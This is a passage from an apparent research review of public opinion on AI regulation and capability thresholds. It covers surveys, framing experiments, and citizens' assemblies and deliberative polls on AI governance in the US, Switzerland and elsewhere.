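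General trust in scientists might not carry over to a particular threshold. Respondents asked about "independent experts" can imagine whichever experts they like, but real experts would have employers, funders and opinions that critics could attack. Zhang and Dafoe cite genetically modified food as a warning. Scientists are among the most trusted groups in the United States and had agreed that such food was safe to eat, but only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well. Many also believed that scientists cared more about their industry than about the public.

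Politics could weaken trust in scientists too. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that Democrats and Republicans saw similar levels of risk in AI but differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The researchers also grouped people by how much authority they gave science, including whether they thought scientists should take part in public decisions. Support for AI research was 75% in the group that gave science the most authority and 50% in the group that gave it the least, but similar shares of the two groups (48% and 53%) considered AI very or extremely risky for society. People who respect science can therefore still be seriously concerned about AI, though the survey doesn't show whether they would accept a threshold that scientists had set.

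### How the ranking looked in 2018

Companies had a better reputation when researchers first asked Americans about AI governance in detail. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018, before most people had used anything like a frontier model. Respondents each rated their confidence in a random selection of organisations, and the researchers counted how many had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in each one.

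Half of respondents had confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and 49% had confidence in the US military to do so. For managing AI's development and use, 41% had confidence in technology companies and only 26% in the federal government. Trust varied by company, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence at all in Facebook, which was then at the centre of a scandal over personal data.

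Technology companies ranked well above the federal government in 2018 but slightly below it in Anthropic's survey seven years later. The questions were too different to measure the change precisely, since people might express "a fair amount" of confidence in a company without saying they trusted it to make decisions. University researchers and independent experts did well in both surveys, although the 2018 question was about building AI and the later one about making decisions.

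Zhang and Dafoe also found that people's trust in these organisations did not predict whether they supported developing AI. In earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, people who trusted the relevant institutions were more willing to accept the technology. The 2018 result is a reason not to treat trust as a substitute for acceptance. But it came from an exploratory analysis of support for AI in general, and trust could still matter when people judge a specific rule.

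### Wanting limits without trusting anyone to set them

In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it, and 19% trusted state and local government. At least 32% of the sample must therefore have wanted government involvement without trusting either level, and that minimum assumes no one trusted both. These two views can be consistent.

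People may decide who should regulate AI by comparing institutions with each other. Zhang and Dafoe cite work by Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba, who found that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. Someone with little confidence in Congress might still want it to regulate OpenAI because they have even less confidence in OpenAI.

Distrust can also create demand for rules. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that people who distrust others tend to want more regulation, even when they consider their government corrupt. Verasight found that 43% of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public. People who suspect the companies' motives have reason to want rules from someone else and to doubt any rule the companies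 helped write.

A third possibility is that people want strict limits because they don't trust anyone to use discretion. A ban on a whole class of systems leaves fewer decisions to officials than a threshold that depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. The former frontier company employee who praised fixed limits as a trustworthy supervisor made a similar argument. Such distrust might help explain why some people prefer a halt over safeguards, although none of the surveys asked them why.

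People may also accept several institutions together when they wouldn't trust any one of them alone. The biology teacher might want a strict threshold for help with biological weapons, but distrust both the company that built the model and the politicians in charge of regulating it. She might still accept a threshold if university scientists proposed it, an independent laboratory tested it and the government enforced it, since each could expose the others' mistakes. The Gallup results are compatible with this, but none of these surveys tested whether respondents would accept a complete arrangement of this kind.

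## What moves support: competing goals, information and framing

Public support for a capability threshold could depend on competing goals, such as economic growth or a lead over China, and on who describes the threshold and how they word it. Researchers need experiments to test whether these factors change support, because ordinary polls show only which opinions tend to go together.

### Human control and other goals

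In September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults how important several goals for AI should be to the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

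People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing between them. The gap of roughly 30 points between human control and competition with China still suggests which of the two they cared about more. But human control is a broad goal, and the question did not mention a threshold.

The poll also found that 64% thought AI development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure for February, 63%, with 16% unsure. In the September poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than those over 60, but in the AI Policy Institute's poll, young voters were much less keen on specific rules than older ones.

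About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with China highly important. Yet in an Economist/YouGov poll a few months earlier, the party gap on speed was only 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

Republicans may have moved towards the position of President Trump, who has argued against slowing down because it might give China an advantage. But two pollsters using different samples and wordings can also get different answers when opinion hasn't changed. One pollster would have to repeat the same question several times to show whether opinion had shifted.

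### Safety against the race with China

Change Research, an American polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, but more of them supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. Swartz, who works for the firm, gives no percentages for this result, so the majority could be narrow. The finding is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, in which 67% still wanted limits after hearing a similar warning about China.

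In a March 2025 Change Research poll, most of these voters also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. CBS News likewise found in September 2026 that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted AI development to slow down.

A country can slow down and stay ahead only if it has a big enough lead or its rival slows down too. That may be why a deal appeals even to voters who might be expected to favour a race. In a May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 77% supported President Trump negotiating the agreement with China described in the survey. All respondents seem to have seen wording that named Trump, so the poll can't show how many would have supported the same agreement under another president.

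Wording can also bias answers to trade-off questions. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could have chosen it out of worry about China. The option resembles a capability threshold because it would withhold models that give dangerous help, but the poll did not specify how much help was too much or what respondents would lose.

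Respondents to a University of Maryland survey read the military version of the argument, that renouncing lethal autonomous weapons could give the upper hand to enemies who used them. They also read arguments for a ban, which they found more convincing. When then asked for a decision, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning such weapons, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Overall support had been 81% in 2024. The result is weak evidence of support for a safeguard that only American companies would have to adopt, because the survey asked about a red line for a kind of weapon, and a treaty would also bind the enemy.

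### Changing the rule itself

The best experimental evidence on competing goals comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

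Proposals aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation. Government authorship and international scope each added only about 3 points. These figures somewhat understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. When proposals differed on these points, people chose safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time and a government's proposal over a technology firm's roughly 53% of the time.

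A 60–40 split is much closer than the result of the Fox News poll, in which eight in ten favoured careful development. The difference is probably partly because the experiment set safety against innovation, which sounds attractive, while Fox News set caution against speed. Some respondents in the experiment also chose carelessly. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

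The small effect of authorship is more surprising, because Americans firmly rejected company-written standards in the polls described earlier. People asked only who should write the rules have nothing else to judge by, but many seem to give the author less weight when they also know a rule's purpose. The small effect is also an average across countries with different preferences. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authorship, those in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

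Respondents in all seven countries preferred safety to innovation, although in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

The experiment suggests that a capability threshold's purpose may affect public support more than who sets it. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not test proposals written by scientists. Their proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and did not specify a capability level that would trigger any action. Respondents could also choose safety without any stated drawback.

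### Endorsements, experts and costs

It is hard to find experiments that vary who endorses an AI rule, how much experts agree on it, which party supports it or what it costs, and there seem to be none on capability thresholds. The available evidence on these influences is indirect.

One question in ARI's poll was unusually close to a question about an expert-set threshold. ARI asked the 750 Republican voters to suppose that national security experts had determined that a new AI system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. In that case, 81% said the federal government should have the authority to delay the system's public release until the risks were addressed, 8% said it should not, and 10% were unsure.

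This question includes a role for experts, two dangers that company thresholds cover, and a consequence. It includes no level fixed in advance, so the experts would be judging a finished model case by case. Respondents also had to assume that the experts had already found a serious threat, so the question skips the difficult part of the process. No respondents saw a version in which company staff or politicians had made the finding, so the result doesn't show that the word "experts" raised support.

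Evidence on party cues is weaker still. An annual Axios Harris poll of company reputations found that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024 (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). By 2026, Democrats had hardly any favourable views of these companies, and Republicans had become more positive. The gap opened under an administration that promotes AI and has removed earlier federal oversight. Voters may have taken their lead from politicians, but they may also have reacted to the companies' conduct or other news.

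Party leaders might have less influence on AI than on older issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. This weak party loyalty could help a threshold that both parties backed, but general distrust of the parties could hurt it. Researchers could easily test this by presenting the same rule with different endorsers.

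Researchers could just as easily vary the drawbacks they mention. They could describe the same weapons threshold to everyone, but tell a random half that its safeguards would sometimes block a biology teacher's question about toxins. The difference in support between the two halves would show how much that drawback matters to people, at least when they answer a survey.

### Warnings of catastrophe

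Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of future catastrophes distracts people from present harms, as some critics of capability thresholds fear. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

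The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
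| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Not asked | -0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of present harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June with a larger American sample.

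The warnings did not push out other worries, apparently because people think about catastrophic risks and present harms separately. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about the two formed distinct clusters, so someone could become more worried about one without changing their view of the other. Participants also considered present harms much more likely than catastrophes at the start, and still considered them more likely after reading about the end of humanity.

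Five headlines followed by an immediate questionnaire are a mild test, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also notes that the result applies to individuals, not institutions, and that the experiments leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. A ministry with a fixed budget may have to choose between testing models for weapons risks and investigating biased hiring software, even if its citizens worry about both.

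Hoes and Gilardi's findings therefore weaken one objection to thresholds, but they do not show that warnings make people support thresholds. Their May experiment included questions on AI governance and policy, but the article focuses on perceptions of risk.

### Messages about everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that to get people to act, campaigners who want stricter AI policy should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The team comes from the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI. They therefore have a practical interest in what works.

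An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about three times. This method stops people from rating everything highly and produces a ranking.

Messages about jobs came first on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with the oldest respondents and Trump voters. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall.

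Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers also note that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of expert warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides involving chatbots.

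The ranking is good evidence of which of these 18 messages Americans found more compelling. It is weaker evidence of whether the messages would mobilise people, because the researchers did not count petitions signed or letters sent, and had no group that saw no message. Even the top-ranked message might not lead anyone to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, often seeing retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, so a badly written one could lower the whole theme's ranking, as seems to have happened with mental health.

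Even if the advice is right, following it may not produce support for capability thresholds. Someone who contacts her representative because she fears for her job will probably want retraining or protection from dismissal, and a limit on AI help with nerve agents gives her neither. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against more extreme risks. Their data don't test whether that demand would follow. The weapons messages are closest to what company thresholds cover, and their middling result suggests that campaigning on these thresholds could win some support, though not easily.

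### Why some people reject the extinction warning

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) describes a follow-up in which Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% of this sample disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme.

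| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

Many people objected more to comparing AI with threats such as nuclear war than to the concern about AI itself. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger people were especially likely to put other problems first. Some rejected talk of extinction but wanted AI to be used carefully and monitored. Moss and Sleegers suggest that people in these groups might support action against AI risks even though they disagreed with the statement.

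A capability threshold might suit some of them better than the statement did. A person who thinks AI isn't dangerous yet can accept a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a dangerous level. Someone who doubts the extinction risk can still want safeguards against a chemical attack. This reasoning would not persuade people who believe a program can only do what its makers tell it, because they would expect no model ever to reach the threshold.

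The comments date from the summer of 2023, and some are out of date, such as the complaint that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. The share of people who consider AI harmless for now may well have fallen since then. People's explanations of their opinions also don't reliably show what would change those opinions. Someone who says they disagreed with the statement because of its comparison with nuclear war might have found another objection if the comparison had been left out.

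### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much longer exposure to the case for extreme risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

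About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose by 6 points, but most people didn't change their answer, and the changes depended on how much they said they already knew about the subject:

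| Earlier familiarity | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

Newcomers' views may have changed most because the arguments were new to them, while the self-described experts had heard them before. But the drop in worry among the experts comes from two people out of ten, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge is too few to show that experts in general would become less worried. They also asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard unfamiliar material might have rated their earlier familiarity lower than they would have beforehand.

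The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The average newcomer there was probably more open to the argument than the average person who has never thought about AI. The matched results also leave out half of those present, who may have reacted differently.

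The study had no control group either. The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the change. But people who answer the same question twice may change their answer anyway, or give the one they think the organisers want. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study. To separate these effects from the effect of the arguments, the organisers could have offered places by lottery and surveyed the people who missed out, or given a randomly chosen half a talk on another subject. A follow-up survey some weeks later would have shown whether the new estimates lasted.

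Nobody asked the audience about a rule. A successful warning could even reduce acceptance of existing thresholds, because a person it convinces that AI will probably destroy humanity might demand a complete halt and regard a company's threshold as a dangerous half-measure.

### Random assignment and correlation

Fairly few claims about what moves opinion on AI rest on random assignment. People find a rule more attractive when it aims at safety than when it aims at innovation, and in some countries slightly more attractive when the government writes it. Alarming headlines raise the perceived danger of catastrophe. The message test also used random selection, but it measured which appeals people prefer, not whether any of them increases support for a rule.

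The evidence for other influences is correlational. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who were older, richer, better educated, more knowledgeable about AI or more worried about its risks were more likely to agree that AI needs regulation. Trust in government, trust in technology firms and left-right ideology were not clearly linked to agreement. The trust results are consistent with the 2018 American finding that trust in institutions did not predict support for developing AI.

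*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 survey in Germany, reached a different conclusion about politics. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others, and linked support for legal requirements on AI strongly to political alignment and to how adequate people considered existing policy. The two findings may be compatible, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology through views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and a person's party can shape her opinions on AI even if those views don't. It is also unclear whether people want stricter laws because they think current policy is inadequate, or call it inadequate because they already want stricter laws.

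Experimental and correlational evidence about perceived risk is easy to confuse. Hoes and Gilardi showed in a randomized experiment that headlines can raise perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier prefer safety-oriented rules more strongly, but they did not experimentally vary perceived risk. These findings do not establish that alarming headlines increase support for strict rules, because a third trait, such as a cautious temperament, could produce both the worry and the preference. To test whether perceived risk affects acceptance of thresholds, researchers would have to change how dangerous people think AI is, then ask the same people whether they would accept a particular threshold.

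## What citizens conclude when they deliberate

People who take part in a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll spend hours or days on a subject, question specialists and hear what strangers think, whereas respondents in a survey experiment spend a few minutes on a rule described to them. DemocracyNext, which designs such events, counts more than 1,000 worldwide. Organisers have held several on AI since 2025, but none of those described below asked citizens to set, approve or reject a specific capability threshold, and there seems to be no record of one that did. The results show what people ask for when they have time to learn about AI in general or about particular uses of it.

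### From the lottery to the vote

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 randomly selected addresses supplied by the national statistics office. The questionnaire also asked whether recipients would give up two weekends, and 177 of the 734 people who replied volunteered. The organisers then drew 40 of the volunteers by a weighted lottery that gave people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection.

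The weighting corrected some of the imbalance among volunteers. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. But weighting can't replace people who never volunteered, and only about 2.5% of those who received a letter did. People with no interest in AI may have been less likely to volunteer.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what it takes to build. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security with the participants. On the second day, participants heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, then worked in small groups to identify the issues that mattered most to them. They had eight clusters of issues by the end of the first weekend and cut these to five on the third day. On the last day,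 they drafted proposals, debated them together, voted where they had to choose, and corrected the wording on a large screen.

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a representative sample, give participants briefing materials, and have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Then they ask the survey questions again. The result is the change in participants' individual answers, so participants don't have to agree on anything or write proposals.

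The better deliberative polls also have a control group of people who answer both surveys without deliberating, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) did for a forum on AI glasses and other wearables. If an AI company suffered a serious accident between the two surveys, both groups might become more cautious, so only a difference between the groups would suggest deliberation had an effect.

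Deliberation can produce different results from an ordinary poll because participants learn new facts and hear objections they hadn't considered. In an assembly, they also write their own options. For example, 90% of the Swiss survey respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, while the assembly proposed a label for work made by humans, which few pollsters would have thought to offer.

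Working in a group can also create pressure to agree. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes using assemblies to govern personal data, notes that assemblies typically reach high rates of agreement. Some of that agreement probably comes from persuasion, and some from reluctance to delay the group at the end of the event. Private questionnaires before and after the event make that reluctance less of a problem.

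### What the Swiss citizens wanted

The 734 survey respondents trusted universities far more than technology companies, but they did not want experts to take over from the government:

| Institution | High trust to develop and use AI responsibly | Should have the main responsibility for governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | No figure |
| Independent oversight bodies, such as expert committees | No figure | 17% |
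| Swiss authorities | 42% | 31% |
| EU regulators (trust) or the EU (responsibility) | 27% | 8% |
| International organisations | 27% | 7% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 6% |
| Don't know | No figure | 27% |

Respondents could name only one body as mainly responsible, so someone who wanted the government to follow expert advice would probably have chosen the government. The 57% also measures trust in universities to develop and use AI, not to regulate other people's models. Even so, both columns are unfavourable to thresholds that companies set for themselves.

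About 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to keep AI development within strict limits, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When they could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 68% chose data protection and about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The 40% is calculated from the EPFL AI Center's figure, which is a share of all answers rather than of people. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew little about AI.

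The assembly's 20 proposals are mostly about living with AI. Participants wanted more public education, retraining for people who lose their jobs, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and stronger copyright. They also wanted more money for sports clubs and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

A few of the participants' proposals concern oversight, and these give experts a role mostly as advisers and auditors. The participants called for a federal AI office, with politicians, experts and citizens jointly guiding its strategy and checking the results, possibly through further assemblies. This mixed group resembles the panels of stakeholders that specialists preferred in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The participants also wanted an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users follow good practice, and a task force of officials, police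 and independent experts to fight cybercrime.

None of the proposals contains a capability threshold. The participants came closest in the preamble to their report, where they asked for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions on its own. They did not say how much autonomy would be too much, what should happen to a system that had it, or who would judge. Someone who wants such limits could still find every company's threshold too strict, too loose or irrelevant.

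After the four days, 39 participants filled in a final questionnaire. On average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. Their views may have changed because of what they had learned, or simply because they had enjoyed two weekends at a university that works on AI. They had just written a list of rules, so the change doesn't mean they wanted fewer of them.

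### Deliberative polls and online dialogues

The largest recent deliberative poll on AI was about agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks such as booking a trip for a user. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part online in November 2025. The lab ran the poll with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash.

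Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical or financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to some of these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. This reasoning is similar to that behind a capability threshold. But the participants were considering what an agent should do for its own user, who can refuse to approve a payment, whereas the victim of a chemical attack has no chance to refuse.

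A month earlier, the lab had held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which it describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. It recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The poll is a useful model for a deliberation about thresholds because it dealt with actual legislation, but the law concerns systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home, not the abilities of frontier models. The Colorado groups were also small. A difference between their final answers alone would have to be about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

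Deliberation can bring opposing groups closer together. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that in an earlier forum on chatbots, which it ran with Meta, chatbot users and non-users started with different views and the gaps between them generally narrowed. A similar effect would matter for thresholds, because heavy users have the most to lose when a company delays a model or adds filters.

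Some disagreements are harder to shift. In December 2024, the Taiwanese participation project vTaiwan held a workshop on regulating AI and measured opinions on five statements before and after the discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and that the group remained polarised on it. People debating thresholds could stay just as divided over how much to leave to companies.

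The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, reaches many more people but asks less of each. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of online questions with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answer through an AI-assisted interface that also collects their reasons. 55% said they trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Among those compared, only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. The published figures are snapshots, so they can't show whether taking part changed anyone's mind.

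One of these rounds, developed alongside the Stanford forum, covered AI agents. In its announcement, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the project notes that trust in AI companies is relatively high in Asia, at about 32%, and trust in government is lower, while in Europe the reverse is true. The project has also found that how much oversight people ask for often depends on whether their society trusts companies or government more. People in Germany might therefore accept a threshold set by a national regulator more readily than people in parts of Asia, even if both were equally worried about the danger.

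Other groups of citizens have discussed AI as part of a broader topic or considered a single use of it. About 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI among their topics (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered using an AI system to distribute electricity during shortages. Their question was narrower than where to set a capability threshold, but probably at least as technical.

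Several frontier developers have consulted the public about how their products should behave. Meta, Microsoft and Cohere took part in the forum on agents, and in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for a chatbot's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. But there is no sign that these companies have asked the public how dangerous a product may be. All four were among the companies that scored 0% when Stelling and colleagues looked in their safety frameworks for any outside input into how much risk to tolerate.

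### Who picks the witnesses and the questions

Organisers can influence the result before anyone votes. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions for the forum: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will build agents and people will use them. A participant who thought some agents were too dangerous to build could say so in discussion, but the event was not designed to measure how many others agreed. When the Collective Intelligence Project announced its part in the forum, one reader objected that users already distrusted the companies involved.

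The Swiss participants had more control, since they chose their own issues. But they could only build on what they knew, and much of that came from one professor at the centre that organised and partly paid for the event. His opening talk covered open models and Swiss AI projects. The assembly later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss open model that EPFL helped to build. The participants could easily have reached that view without him, given how much the Swiss trust their universities, but an assembly organised by a consumer group or a trade union might have produced a different list.

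Newcomers to the subject became more worried after hearing Nate Soares at the Harvard event, while the Swiss participants, who heard an introduction from an AI centre, came away more favourable to AI. The two audiences answered different questions and neither study reports a control group, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own that the speakers made the difference. Still, an assembly on thresholds would probably reach different conclusions depending on which of these speakers opened it.

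People who design these events try to keep them neutral. At EPFL, a separate association, Demoscan, designed the process and ran the discussions, and participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. For the forum on agents, academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research which found that elites cannot easily manipulate assemblies by how they frame an issue.

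These are reasonable defences against a slanted argument, but they work less well when an argument is missing, because participants who never hear an objection can't mark the organisers down for leaving it out. A panel of checkers can also miss an omission if all its members share an assumption. On thresholds, the obvious witnesses would be company staff who run the tests and scientists who advise them, most of whom already think thresholds are worth having. An assembly would also need to hear from someone who prefers transparency rules, someone who wants a complete halt, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Letting participants call more witnesses after the first round would help.

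Researchers can also test how much each part of a deliberative poll matters, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* refers to experiments that separate these parts. For a threshold, organisers could give two randomly chosen groups the same briefing but different expert witnesses. If both groups accepted the threshold, it would be much harder to claim that the witnesses had determined the result.

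### Meetings of invited stakeholders

Some events called assemblies do not choose their participants by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly", the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They recommended long-term investment in AI skills and computing, and a legal test of public benefit before private companies could use Scottish health data.

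These proposals are what one would expect from people who run public services and fund research. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, argues that stakeholders produce practical ideas across sectors when they have time and structure. He may well be right, but practical ideas from professionals aren't evidence of what the public would accept. The participants seem to have recognized this, because one of their main recommendations was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with randomly chosen members. In support of the idea, the university cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

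A meeting in London in December 2025 came much closer to the subject of thresholds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference. The experts included officials, academics, campaigners and staff of frontier AI companies. The organisers asked which AI risks should never be permitted and how governments could define and enforce red lines against them.

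The experts discussed seven areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and the manipulation of children. One of their red lines was close to a capability threshold. Under it, a model should not reach the public if it could shift people's beliefs, or make them emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy. They suggested measuring such abilities by comparing what people can do with and without AI. They also proposed automatic restrictions when models reached certain levels of capability, but left those levels "yet to be defined".

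The specialists had good reasons for leaving the levels open. Participants pointed out that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and that this happens gradually, so any cut-off would be technically and politically contentious. The Future Society also says that the listed red lines had notable support but not full consensus. If 76 specialists couldn't settle on a level in several hours, it would be unfair to expect 40 residents to invent one. Residents might find it easier to choose between two or three worked-out levels.

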